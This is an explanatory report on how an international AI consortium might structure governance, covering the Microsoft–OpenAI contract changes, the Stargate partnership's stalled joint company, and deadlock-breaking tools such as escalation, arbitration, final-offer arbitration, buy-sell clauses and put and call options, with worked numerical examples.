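OpenAI can no longer shorten Microsoft's licence or stop its payments to Microsoft by announcing a breakthrough. Nadella told investors that Microsoft planned to "fully exploit" its access through 2032, according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models, which The Information puts at 20%. In return, Microsoft gave up exclusivity. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, reports that OpenAI still accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about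 11% of the total, in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026.

OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company. It also knows when its payments will end and their maximum total. The October terms had no published end date for the revenue share other than the panel's verification, so a sceptical panel could have kept OpenAI paying well past 2030. But OpenAI lost its income from Microsoft's sales and the chance to stop paying early.

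Neither company replaced the protection that the original clause was meant to provide. Under the published terms, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, whatever those models can do. The licence is no longer exclusive, so other outside companies could also get access to a dangerous system, which spreads it more widely instead of holding it back. A consortium that wants both certainty and protection could set fixed dates for payments and ordinary licences, and make access to the most capable models depend on specific tests that the members agree on before anyone knows the results.

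### Stargate: a company that its partners could not agree on

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (21 January 2025) describes "a new company" that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI in the United States, including $100 billion immediately. The first funders were OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. SoftBank would be responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. According to the announcement, the partners were still finalising definitive agreements.

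Most of what the public knows about the next year comes from three unnamed people involved in the project, who spoke to The Information. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* summarises their account. By February 2026 the venture had hired nobody and was not developing any data centres. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had been arguing since at least the previous summer about who was responsible for what and how to structure the partnership. OpenAI tried to build data centres by itself, but lenders would not finance a company with such heavy losses. It then went back to Oracle and SoftBank, dealing with each separately.

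The companies said much less in public. All three declined to comment on the report. OpenAI's chief financial officer had said at Davos that the company was deliberately working with partners to protect its balance sheet, which fits the unnamed sources' account but does not confirm a dispute. In their statement of 27 February, OpenAI and Microsoft still referred to "the Stargate project" as a large infrastructure initiative. The name may therefore have stayed in use after the joint company ended, as a label for a collection of separate deals.

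Those deals are public, though some of the terms are known only from The Information's sources. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle announced a contract for 4.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity. They reportedly share the extra cost if construction is late or over budget, and the savings if it costs less than expected. Under a reported compromise between OpenAI and SoftBank for a site in Texas, a SoftBank subsidiary, SB Energy, develops and owns the data centre, while OpenAI controls the design and signs a long lease. The compromise settles who controls what the partners build, which the January announcement had left open when it made one partner responsible for money and another for operations.

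The two-party contracts have since grown. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that OpenAI leased the campus in August 2026. OpenAI had reportedly hoped to secure the same capacity in total through SoftBank and Oracle by the end of 2025, but failed. In November, Oracle said that its contract with OpenAI was fully funded and that reports to the contrary were wrong, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). That is Oracle's own assurance, but it suggests that the partners found a workable alternative to the joint company. With separate contracts, a dispute between OpenAI and SoftBank over who owns a site need not delay Oracle's construction elsewhere.

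### Why an exit clause could not have helped

An exit clause binds the partners only once they have signed it. If they are still arguing about who will control the company, they probably haven't settled what a departing member would be owed. There may also be no votes to count or shares to buy. Each partner can block the venture by not signing, and can leave with whatever it brought. Registering a company would change little if the partners had not yet agreed on who would fund and run it.

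When Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated, their existing contract stayed in force, so each knew what it would have if the talks failed. That put them in a much better position than Stargate's partners, who had no working arrangement to fall back on. The Stargate delay was expensive, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI had to cover its computing needs through deals with Amazon, Google and the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras.

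Partners can protect themselves during this period with a short interim agreement. Courts can enforce a promise to negotiate in good faith. Two American drug companies, SIGA and PharmAthene, had promised to negotiate a licence for a smallpox drug in line with a term sheet marked as non-binding. When the drug's prospects improved, SIGA demanded much better terms. In 2013 Delaware's Supreme Court held that SIGA had acted in bad faith and that PharmAthene could claim the profits it would have made from the deal. A lower court later awarded PharmAthene $113 million plus interest. The value of a frontier model could rise just as sharply while its owners are negotiating.

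Suppose A, B, C and D have announced their consortium but have not signed the founding agreement. C pays for chips that A installs in its data centre, and B sends engineers to help. If the talks collapse, A has C's chips, and B's engineers know A's training methods. C may have to sue to get its money back, and A may have no contract that stops B from using what its engineers learned. A short preliminary agreement could prevent most of these problems by setting out who owns equipment that arrives before the founding agreement takes effect, what each member may do with the information it receives, and the date on which the talks end if nobody has signed.

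## How can members break a deadlock without ending the venture?

Members with a signed agreement can follow the procedure it sets for deadlocks. This usually starts with a pause and a conversation and, if that fails, moves in steps to a binding decision. Ankura's *Who's in Charge?* (2020), a consultancy's comparison of 30 agreements between two equal owners, found that 80% sent disputes up to senior executives, 17% provided for mediation and 57% for binding arbitration. Only 27% let an owner leave or end the venture over a lasting deadlock. Among ventures with several partners in Ankura's wider database, 9% did, so members of a larger consortium often have no way out of a deadlock other than this procedure.

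### When a disagreement becomes a deadlock

Suppose the example consortium spends $1 billion a year on training. A wants to double that, but B, C and D refuse. Assume the agreement treats the budget as a major decision, so A falls short of the two-thirds it needs.

Whether this is a deadlock depends on how the agreement defines one. A typical clause lists the decisions it covers and requires a proposal to fail at two meetings in a row. A member then sends the others a written notice, which starts the period for resolving the deadlock. The list of decisions matters most because B, C and D bargained for a veto over major spending. If A could take every refusal to an arbitrator, they would have only a right to be heard. Since the consortium needs some training budget but not one of $2 billion, a careful clause would treat the lack of any budget as a deadlock and A's failure to get a bigger one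 as an ordinary defeat.

The agreement should also cover what happens while the deadlock lasts. In 30% of the agreements that Ankura reviewed, last year's budget carries over until the owners agree on a new one, sometimes with an increase for inflation. This keeps the staff paid, but it favours whoever wants to spend less, and more so in AI than in most industries. If the leader's spending grows as fast as the cost of the leading cluster, a consortium that matched the leader one year and repeated its budget the next would be spending only about half as much as the leader. The members could tie the automatic increase to an index of computing costs, but that would commit B, C and D to rising bills.

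### The steps of the ladder

The times below are typical of what contracts allow, except for arbitration, where they depend mostly on the arbitrators and the procedure.

| Step | Who decides | Time | What it costs the loser | Disputes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off | Nobody | 1 to 4 weeks | Delay | Quarrels and misunderstandings |
| Escalation | Chief executives or ministers, jointly | 2 to 6 weeks | Delay, perhaps a concession elsewhere | Business judgements |
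| Mediation | The members, with a mediator's help | 1 to 2 months | A share of the fee | Disputes in which both sides want a deal |
| Casting vote | The chair or an independent director | Days | It must accept the decision | Small business decisions that cannot wait |
| Expert determination | A named expert | 1 to 2 months | It must comply, with almost no appeal | Valuations and technical facts |
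| Arbitration | One or three arbitrators | 3 months to over 2 years | Compliance or damages, often part of the winner's legal costs | Breach of contract |

During a cooling-off period, the members agree not to sue. An AI consortium also needs a standstill, because A runs the data centre and could otherwise start the larger training run during that period. In return for A holding off, B, C and D would keep paying their contributions.

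Escalation is the most common step, though perhaps not the most effective. Mondaq's *50/50 JVs Paved with Good Intentions* argues that it usually continues the deadlock, because the managers who disagreed brief their own chiefs with the same arguments. But chief executives can make trades that project managers cannot, as Altman and Nadella reportedly did in April 2026. Ministers can offer even more, such as market access or help on an unrelated treaty, but they have less time for any one dispute and may lose office before it is resolved.

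A mediator helps the members negotiate but cannot impose a result. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation that offers both mediation and arbitration, received 36 requests for mediation in 2025 and 881 for arbitration, according to its *Dispute Resolution 2025 Statistics* (2026). The mediations cost $34,000 on average, while the average amount in dispute was about $71 million. Mediation is therefore worth trying, provided the agreement sets a deadline for it. Otherwise a member who is happy with the old budget can prolong the talks indefinitely.

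A casting vote is quick, but it gives one person a lot of power. Ankura describes a chemical venture in the Middle East that limits the casting vote to mid-level financial decisions, such as capital projects worth $1 million to $3 million, and lets the owners take turns appointing the chair who holds it. In the example consortium, giving A a casting vote on major decisions would abolish the two-thirds rule. If the vote rotated, B could set the budget in some years even though A pays 52% of it.

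An independent director is easier to accept if the job is narrow. Two owners of an aerospace and defence venture could not agree on which business belonged to the venture and which they could compete for separately. They appointed an independent director to decide that question and gave the director no other vote.

### Expert determination

In an expert determination, the members agree in advance to accept a specialist's answer. The expert might be an accountant who values a share or an engineer who measures how much computing power a training run used. Each side usually submits a short written case, often without a hearing.

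Courts rarely interfere with an expert's decision. In *Nikko Hotels v MEPC* (1991), an English judge explained that the decision binds the parties even if it is mistaken, unless the expert answered a different question from the one they asked. Members therefore have to accept the risk of an honest mistake, and they should word the question very carefully. Microsoft and OpenAI did not publish the wording of the question for their AGI panel.

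An expert's answer is also harder to enforce than an arbitrator's. A member that ignores the answer breaks the contract, but the others then have to go to a court or an arbitrator to make that member comply.

### Arbitration, fast and slow

Arbitrators hear evidence and legal argument, much as judges do, but the parties help choose them and normally cannot appeal their decisions on the merits. They are well suited to deciding whether A broke its promise to give the others access to the model. But a full case is slow. ICC cases that ended with a final award in 2025 took 27 months on average, with a median of 23.

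The ICC also has an expedited procedure, in which a single arbitrator should decide within six months. In 2025, 84 of 130 expedited awards (65%) came on or around that deadline. For new agreements, the procedure now applies automatically only to disputes worth up to $4 million, but ICC's *Unveiling the 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules, part 3* (2026) notes that parties have chosen it for disputes worth hundreds of millions.

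Since 1 June 2026, parties have been able to agree to use an even faster option. The arbitrator must decide within three months of the first case conference, and the parties can agree to do without written reasons. ICC's *Unveiling the 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules, part 4* (2026) recommends this option for simple disputes or for one distinct part of a larger dispute, such as a technology question or a price adjustment. The faster option does not allow parties to be added later or cases to be merged. If B started a case against A alone, C and D could not join it, so a four-member consortium's clause would have to require every case to include all the affected members from the start.

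Some disputes cannot wait even three months. Suppose C learns that D is about to copy the model weights to its own servers in breach of the agreement. Appointing arbitrators takes weeks, so C can ask the ICC for an emergency arbitrator, who can order D to stop until the full tribunal is in place. The emergency arbitrator has 15 days to issue the order. Under the 2026 rules, C can also request a preliminary order without D's knowledge, since a warning would give D time to finish copying. D must get a chance to respond immediately afterwards.

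C should not count on winning an emergency application. The ICC received 30 in 2025, and they led to 25 orders. Emergency arbitrators rejected the request in 15 of those orders, granted it in full in six and granted part of it in four. An emergency order is also temporary. It can preserve the weights or maintain B's access, but it cannot set next year's budget.

### Why final-offer arbitration pulls offers together

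In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one offer and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it. It is also called baseball arbitration because Major League Baseball has used it for salary disputes since the 1970s. Only one of the 30 agreements in Ankura's comparison included it.

Suppose A charges the consortium a yearly fee for running the data centre, and the members cannot agree on the amount. The arbitrator will pick whichever offer is closer to the figure he or she considers fair. Both sides expect that figure to be about $100 million, with a standard deviation of $10 million, so they think there is roughly a two-in-three chance that it lies between $90 million and $110 million. B, C and D together offer $87.5 million.

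| A asks for | Chance that A's offer wins | Average fee A can expect |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 73% | $96.7 million |
| $112.5 million | 50% | $100 million |
| $130 million | 19% | $95.6 million |
| $150 million | 3% | $89.4 million |

If A asks for $130 million and B, C and D offer $87.5 million, the midpoint is $108.75 million, and A wins only if the arbitrator's figure is higher. A does best by asking for about $112.5 million, and by the same reasoning, $87.5 million is the best offer for B, C and D. An ordinary arbitrator who split the difference would instead award A $108.75 million if it asked for $130 million and $118.75 million if it asked for $150 million, so A would gain by exaggerating.

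The offers still end up $25 million apart. Powers (2015), in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, gives the general formula for this kind of uncertainty, which puts each side's best offer √(2π)/2, or about 1.25, standard deviations from the expected figure. Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, found gaps of two or more standard deviations for most common distributions and doubted that the method would make the two sides converge. The gap shrinks if the arbitrator is more predictable, to about $7.5 million with a standard deviation of $3 million. Members can make the arbitrator more predictable by agreeing in advance how to calculate a fair fee, for example from what cloud companies charge for the same chips.

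In 1996 New Jersey changed its default method for police and fire officers' pay disputes from final-offer to conventional arbitration. Kong, Silveira and Tang (2025), in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, fitted a model to the earlier cases and used it to estimate how later cases would have gone under final-offer arbitration. The expected gap between the two sides' offers was more than twice as large under conventional arbitration. But conventional awards came closer to the ideal wage under state law, because the arbitrator could choose a number between the two offers. Final-offer arbitration is therefore probably a good way to set a yearly fee, where a quick and roughly fair answer is enough, but a worse way to value a model worth billions.

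Final-offer arbitration also works badly when a dispute involves both money and other issues. Stevens, who proposed the method in 1966, warned that an arbitrator who had to choose between whole packages might face two unworkable ones. Powers disagrees, and shows that in his model both sides make reasonable offers on every issue. However, the model assumes that both sides put the same monetary value on each issue. Members might agree on the value of a fee or a maintenance bill, but they are unlikely to agree on the value of a safety rule.

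### Enforcing an award against a firm or a state

If a firm ignores an award, the winner can use the New York Convention of 1958, which requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce awards made in other member countries, with a few exceptions. A court can refuse if the loser had no fair chance to present its case, if the arbitrators went beyond the question put to them, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy, but it cannot reconsider who was right. The law firm Watson Farley & Williams notes that awards under the ICC's new three-month procedure can be enforced this way too. If A owed B money, B could pursue A's bank accounts in many countries. An order to hand over model weights would be harder to enforce, because the weights are in A's country and its government might forbid their export.

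States have two kinds of immunity in foreign courts. One protects them from lawsuits, and a state normally gives it up when it agrees to arbitrate. The other protects their property from seizure, and a state keeps it unless it explicitly waives it, although American and British courts can often let a creditor seize property the state uses for business even without a waiver. Embassies, warships and central bank reserves are normally exempt from seizure. A state-owned data centre abroad that sold access to a model might count as business property, while one that served the army would not. B, C and D would be safer with an explicit waiver from A and a cash deposit in a neutral country.

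Courts in the country where an arbitration has its legal seat can annul the award, so the members of an AI consortium should choose a seat outside the host's country. In 2011 the Indian government had Antrix, the commercial arm of its space agency, cancel a satellite contract with a company called Devas because it wanted the radio frequencies for strategic uses. An ICC tribunal awarded Devas $562.5 million in 2015, but the arbitration had its seat in India, and an Indian court annulled the award in 2022 on grounds that included fraud. Devas's investors were still trying to enforce it in American courts in 2025.

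Disputes between states, or between a state and a firm, can also go to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which helps the parties set up a tribunal for each case. An award between two states binds them under international law, but the winner usually has to rely on diplomatic pressure to collect. Iran's dispute with France over Eurodif, a jointly owned uranium enrichment company, took more than a decade to settle.

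Secrecy makes these cases even harder, because a state may refuse to show arbitrators how it trained a model or what its security services found in it. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain withheld naval orders from the International Court of Justice, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal. An AI consortium could copy a partial solution from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's 2011 rules for outer space disputes, which let the tribunal appoint a confidentiality adviser. The adviser reads the secret material and answers specific questions about it without showing it to the other side or the arbitrators.

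### Can the ladder settle A's budget?

Suppose the agreement does let A escalate its budget proposal, with two weeks for cooling off, a month for the chief executives and six weeks for mediation. These talks would take about three months. An expert might need another six weeks, while a full arbitration of median length would bring the total to about 26 months. Leading developers release new frontier models every few months. If a developer releases one every three months, it would release one model by the end of the talks and eight by the end of the arbitration. The expert's decision would come halfway between the first and second releases.

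By then, an award in A's favour might be worth little. If training budgets grew as fast as Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading cluster, the leader's budget would have roughly quadrupled, and A's $2 billion would be half as large relative to it as the original $1 billion had been. The consortium could shorten the ladder to just under seven weeks by allowing a week for cooling off, ten days for the chief executives and 30 days for an expert, with mediation running alongside.

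An outsider who can decide quickly may still be the wrong person to decide. Ankura's *When Partners Can Punt Disputes to a Third Party* (2023) argues that neutral experts are good at factual questions with clear standards, but work less well or not at all for subjective ones, such as whether a venture should expand. A's proposal raises that kind of subjective question. If the members share costs in proportion to ownership, an arbitrator who chose $2 billion would make B, C and D each pay another $160 million based on the arbitrator's own forecast, and would lose nothing if it was wrong. The same objection applies to a decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

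The usual reply is to give the expert a narrower question. An expert can check whether A's price for computing time matches the market, or whether the last model reached a score that the members chose when they signed. If they had also agreed that reaching the score would release another $500 million, the expert would not have to judge whether the spending was wise. Some ventures let the expert decide more. In a South American renewable energy project, an engineering firm decides whether a disputed change to the work plan is "reasonable and necessary". If it is, the change goes ahead. This is close to a business judgement, but the definition of "reasonable and necessary" ties the decision to goals that the owners had already written down.

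This is a good reply when the members disagree about facts. But B may accept all of A's figures and still prefer to spend its $160 million on hospitals or a rival model, and an expert cannot show that this preference is mistaken.

A sole-risk clause handles that situation better because it lets the members who want an investment make it at their own expense. In an Australian oil and gas venture with six partners, those who vote for a new well pay for it and keep the proceeds. If the new well reduces the output of the old ones, they compensate the others, and a petroleum engineer settles any dispute over the amount. Similarly, A could pay the extra $1 billion itself and compensate B, C and D for any computing time that its larger run took from shared work. An expert could measure that time from the data centre's logs. The members would have to agree beforehand on who would own the resulting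 model and whether the others could buy in later.

Only 12% of the equally owned ventures in Ankura's data have such a clause. It works only if the members can separate the investment from the rest of the business and the objection is to the investment's cost. If D voted against the larger run because it thought the resulting model would be dangerous, having A pay for the run would not make D any safer.

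## How do buy-sell clauses work, and do they suit several unequal members?

If members can neither settle a dispute nor pay for their plans separately, one of them can buy the other out. But it is hard to agree on a price when each already knows whether it will buy or sell. Under a buy-sell clause, which lawyers also call a shotgun or a Texas shootout, one owner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price. The first owner doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling, so it has a reason to name a fair price, just as a child cutting a cake has a reason to cut evenly when another child picks the first piece.

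Suppose two firms each own half of an AI lab, and the first names a price of $500 million for a half. The second can either sell its half at that price or buy the first firm's half for the same amount. If the lab is worth $1.4 billion, the second firm will buy, and the first will have sold a $700 million stake for $500 million. Naming too high a price is just as risky, because the second firm will then sell and the first will overpay.

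*Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses* (de Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2006) describes the usual wording, which defines a deadlock and then lets either owner send the other an irrevocable notice naming a single price. The owners of the German television channel VOX had such a clause, and so did the owners of a chain of Levi's shops. Most corporate lawyers recommend it only for two owners with roughly equal shares, which is also the easiest case to analyse.

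### What price should the proposer name?

Assume that each owner knows what the whole business is worth to itself but not to the other owner. The proposer knows only that the other owner's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for $10 billion. The proposer values the business at v and names a price p for the whole, so a half share costs p/2. The other owner buys if its own valuation is above p and sells if it is below, so the chance that it sells is p.

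If the other owner sells, the proposer ends up with v − p/2. If the other owner buys, the proposer gets p/2. On average the proposer can expect

p(v − p/2) + (1 − p)(p/2) = pv + p/2 − p².

This is highest where its slope, v + 1/2 − 2p, is zero, so the best price is p = v/2 + 1/4.

Only a proposer that values the business at exactly 0.5 should name its true value. One with a higher valuation will probably buy, so it names a price below its valuation, and one with a lower valuation names a price above it. A proposer that values the business at 0.8 names 0.65. If the other owner values it at 0.7, that owner buys, although the business would have been worth 0.1 more in the proposer's hands. Naming 0.65 was still reasonable, because it brings the proposer 0.4225 on average, whereas naming 0.8 would bring 0.4 whatever the other owner did.

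In this model, the wrong owner gets the business one time in eight, and the average loss is modest, at about 1.6% of what the business would be worth with the right owner. Many partners would accept that to separate in weeks instead of years.

### Bidding for the right to choose

In the example, the trouble came from who made the offer. If the owner with the valuation of 0.7 had gone first, it would have named 0.6, and the owner with 0.8 would have bought. In general, the business goes to the owner who values it more if the one whose valuation is closer to the median makes the offer. The owners cannot simply compare valuations, because each has a reason to lie.

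De Frutos and Kittsteiner propose letting the owners bid for the right to choose whether to buy or sell. The bids rise until one owner drops out. That owner must name the buy-sell price, and the other pays them the final bid and then chooses. Choosing is worth most to an owner whose valuation of the business is unusually high or low, because the price will probably be far from that valuation, and the owner can gain by buying below it or selling above it. The owner whose valuation is closer to the median therefore drops out first, and the business goes to whoever values it more.

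Something like this happened in London, where Comcast UK and Telewest each owned half of a cable company. In 1998 Comcast announced that it wanted to sell its cable interests to a third company, NTL. After negotiations, the owners agreed that Comcast's side would name the price. It named about £428 million in 1999, and Telewest bought. Telewest also agreed to buy another cable company for £125 million, and de Frutos and Kittsteiner think that the sums it paid included a payment for the right to choose whether to buy or sell.

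Most buy-sell clauses do not specify which owner makes the first offer. Each owner may then wait for the other, and two partners in Ontario asked a court to decide who should go first.

### Why do owners rarely use the clause?

*Trigger Happy or Gun Shy* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) reports a survey in which an American association of real estate investment trusts asked its members about buy-sell clauses. All 33 respondents had the clauses in their agreements, but 82% said they rarely or never used them. The survey does not show why. Their partnerships may seldom have broken down, or the owners may have found another way to separate.

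Brooks and colleagues argue that an owner usually does better with an ordinary offer than with a buy-sell offer. Suppose a business is worth nothing while its two owners stay together but $2 million under either one alone. With a buy-sell offer, the proposer can do no better than an even split of the $2 million. If it can instead make one final offer for the other's half, it can offer a few dollars, and the other owner should accept because its half is worth nothing while the deadlock lasts. The proposer can therefore use the deadlock that the clause was supposed to end as leverage.

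The Danish brewer Carlsberg seems to have reasoned along these lines. It and the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle jointly owned a large Russian brewing business under an agreement with a shootout clause. Instead of using the clause, Carlsberg joined with Heineken to bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle. Scottish & Newcastle went to arbitration, claiming that this breached the agreement, but accepted the takeover in 2008 before the tribunal was due to rule.

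To test the theory, Brooks and colleagues had 116 students at the University of Alberta bargain over an imaginary business for real money. Two players each owned half of the business, which was worth 150 tokens or, one time in four, 400. It would be worth 100 more under a single owner. One player could offer to buy, offer to sell or make a buy-sell offer. If the other rejected an offer to buy or to sell, they remained joint owners and didn't gain the extra 100.

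| Who knew the value | Ordinary offers, as a share of all offers | Bargains that failed, low value | Bargains that failed, high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 94% (low value), 91% (high) | 14% | 16% |
| Only the player receiving the offer | 84% | 24% | 51% |
| Only the player making the offer | 62% (low value), 72% (high) | 26% | 39% |

Most players avoided the clause in every version. The failure rate was highest, at 51%, when the uninformed player made the offer and the business was valuable. The most common offer in that case was 105 tokens for the other half. Players who knew that the business was worth 400 always refused, because their half was worth 200. Yet 105 was a sensible offer, because the business was usually worth only 150. If the other player accepted whenever the business was worth 150, the proposer could expect 158.75 tokens, compared with 125 from the best buy-sell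 offer.

A buy-sell clause can be useful even if nobody invokes it. In an interview with the law blog New York Business Divorce, Spier points out that an owner is less likely to make outrageous demands when the other can respond with a buy-sell notice. An owner that would struggle to buy the other out benefits less, because its notice is a weaker threat.

### Who should have to make the offer?

Some owners know much more about the business than their partners do. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) studies a business with two equal owners, only one of whom knows its exact value. It is worth between 400 and 1,000 to them together, plus another 200 if one of them takes it over. If the uninformed owner has to name a price, its best choice is 450 for a half, which is half the average value including the extra 200. The informed owner then buys if the business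 is worth more than average and sells if it is worth less. On average, the informed owner gets 525 and the uninformed owner gets 375.

If the informed owner has to name the price first, the uninformed one can protect itself by tossing a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. Suppose the informed owner names a price 50 too low. It gains 50 if the other owner sells and loses 50 if the other owner buys. Lying gains it nothing on average, so it may as well name the true value, and each owner can expect 450.

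But if the agreement doesn't say who must make the offer, each owner would rather the other did. In a small experiment by Landeo and Spier, with 36 participants, neither player made an offer in 24% of such cases, and the deadlock continued. Uninformed players earned 389 on average, compared with 453 when the informed player had to make the offer. Only 28% of cases with an assigned proposer ended in an exactly even split, compared with 10% without one.

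It is often hard to know at the outset which owner will be better informed when they fall out, so Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotguns and Deadlocks*, want judges to decide who names the price once a deadlock has arisen. The judge in *Fulk*, the Delaware case in which either owner could buy the whole venture, did something similar by ordering one of them to name a buy-sell price. According to New York Business Divorce's *How Should Courts Maximize Shareholder Value When Dissolving 50/50 Private Companies* (2013), the judge also placed a temporary non-solicitation ban on whichever owner sold. Such bans normally stop a former owner from luring away customers or staff. An AI lab would probably want one too, since a seller that hired back the lab's best engineers could take much of its value.

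In an AI consortium the operator will almost certainly know more than the other members, so the founders could agree from the start that the operator must name the price. In the example, that would be A.

Courts can be strict about these clauses. In *Crain v. Northern* (2026), a Texas Business Court case, two men each owned half of three property companies. In August 2024 Northern named his prices, including $1 million for Crain's half of one company. Crain had 30 days to choose between buying and selling, and under the agreement silence counted as a decision to sell. He did not answer, refused Northern's cheques and sued him over a separate property deal Northern had made. In January 2026 the court ordered Crain to transfer his shares at Northern's prices, without first deciding whether that deal had broken their agreement.

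A government would find such a deadline hard to meet. If B is a state whose parliament must approve large purchases, 30 days may not be enough to hold a vote, let alone raise the money. B could then lose its share of a frontier model because its parliament was in recess. A consortium with state members should allow more time and should probably not treat silence as consent to sell.

### What changes with four members?

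The Texas clause let a member send its notice to any other member. If A used the same wording against B and valued the whole consortium at $10 billion, B could sell its 16% for $1.6 billion or buy A's 52% for $5.2 billion. Either way, C and D would have no say in the sale, and one member would end up with 68%, enough to pass major decisions alone under the two-thirds rule.

Unequal shares also distort the price. If the proposer owns a share s of a two-owner business, the same calculation as before gives p = (v + s)/2. An owner with 80% that values the business at 0.5 therefore names a price of 0.65, because it has a lot to sell and little to buy. A partner that values the business at 0.6 will sell at that price, although it values the business more and should buy. With an 80/20 split, the owner that values the business less ends up with it 17% of the time, up from 12.5% with equal shares.

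In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) ask when a procedure for dissolving a partnership among several owners can meet four conditions. The business must go to the member that values it most, no member may gain by lying about its valuation, no member may expect to do worse than by keeping its share, and the members' payments to one another must add up to zero. They assume that each member knows only its own valuation and that all valuations are drawn independently from the same distribution.

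The hardest member to satisfy is one that expects, on average, neither to buy nor to sell. With n members, the chance that a valuation u is the highest is G(u) = F(u)ⁿ⁻¹. For a member with a share r, the most reluctant valuation is therefore the v\* at which G(v\*) = r. Cramton and colleagues prove that efficient dissolution is possible if and only if the following expression, added up over all the members, is at least zero:

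∫ (1 − F(u)) u dG(u), taken from v\* to the highest possible valuation, minus ∫ F(u) u dG(u), taken from the lowest possible valuation to v\*.

Roughly, the condition holds if the gains from giving the business to the member who values it most are large enough to pay every member to report their valuation truthfully. If valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, each member's part of the sum is ((n − 1)/n) × (1/(n + 1) − (v\*)ⁿ), where v\* is r^(1/(n−1)) and r is the member's share. The condition is then that the sum of r^(n/(n−1)) over all the shares is at most n/(n + 1).

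With four members, the test raises each share to the power 4/3 and adds the results, and the limit is 0.80. Shares of 52%, 16%, 16% and 16% give about 0.68, so the example consortium passes. Shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give about 0.86 and fail. If the three small members hold equal shares, efficient dissolution becomes impossible once A owns more than about 76%.

Concentrated ownership causes problems because an owner that is almost certain to be the seller has an incentive to exaggerate the value. In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, in their standard model, no procedure could guarantee an efficient sale from a sole owner to a buyer when each side's valuation was private. A member with a moderate share might end up buying or selling, so exaggerating could cost it money.

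Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game that works whenever the condition holds. The small members first compensate the large one for giving up its advantage. All members then submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the business. Each member pays its own bid minus the average of the others' bids, and receives money if the result is negative.

Suppose the example consortium could be worth anything up to $10 billion to each member. B, C and D first pay A about $0.62 billion each. The members then bid as the theory predicts, far below their valuations, because a bid costs money even if it loses.

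| Member | Value it puts on the whole | Value of its own share to it | Bid | Total paid or received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (52%) | $6 billion | $3.12 billion | $0.97 billion | Receives $2.71 billion |
| B (16%) | $9 billion | $1.44 billion | $4.92 billion | Pays $5.04 billion |
| C (16%) | $5 billion | $0.80 billion | $0.47 billion | Receives $0.89 billion |
| D (16%) | $3 billion | $0.48 billion | $0.06 billion | Receives $1.44 billion |

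B values the consortium most and gets it, but A receives $2.71 billion for a share it values at $3.12 billion. Before the bids came in, A could expect to end up with about $3.69 billion on average, so it had good reason to take part, but it would also have good reason to back out once it saw the result. The game therefore works only if the members commit before they see the bids, and it would be hard to hold A to that commitment while the data centre is on its territory.

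Another difficulty, which Cramton and colleagues acknowledge, is that the game's designer must know the distribution of the members' valuations to calculate the compensation payments. Ordinary auctions do not require this, but they achieve the same result only when the shares are very close to equal, which shares of 52/16/16/16 are not.

### What do larger ventures use instead?

Ventures with several members usually rely on narrower rights. These are easier to draft and enforce, but they are not designed to identify the member that values the business most.

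A *put option* lets a member make the others buy its share at a price set by an agreed method. It suits B, C and D because they can leave without finding a buyer or proving that A has done anything wrong. But it can start a run. If the consortium is worth $10 billion and all three small members use their options after a failed training run, A owes them $4.8 billion when it can least afford it. The agreement could limit how much the members must buy back in a year. Mondaq's *Texas Business Court Enforces Put Right Trigger* warns that a Texas court may not excuse buyers just because they lack the money. The court left open whether the buyers in that case had made "reasonable efforts" to repurchase the share.

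A *call option* lets the other members force one member to sell its stake. Founders can tie it to specific events, such as a missed contribution, a leak of the model weights or a foreign company's takeover of the member. The price is often lower if the member is at fault. That gives the others a reason to blame the member, so somebody independent should decide whether the event has happened.

Both options need a price. A fixed formula is quick, but its price soon stops matching the share's real value. If B can always get back what it paid in plus interest, it will leave when the model falls behind and stay when the model is ahead, so the others carry its risk. An *appraisal* by an independent valuer follows the real value more closely, but the agreement should say in advance whether to discount B's share for lack of control. Because B cannot outvote A, an outside buyer would pay less for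 its 16% share than 16% of the value of the whole consortium. If the consortium is worth $10 billion and the valuer takes off 30%, B gets $1.12 billion instead of $1.6 billion. The agreement should also say how to value chips that are losing value during the appraisal.

Under a *right of first refusal*, a member that has found an outside buyer must first offer its share to the other members on the same terms. This keeps strangers out, but it also deters bidders, who may spend months studying the business only for an existing member to take the deal. The way members divide the share affects who gains control. If A can take all of B's 16%, it again passes two-thirds. If the others buy in proportion to what they already own, A reaches only 61.9%, and C and D together can still block it.

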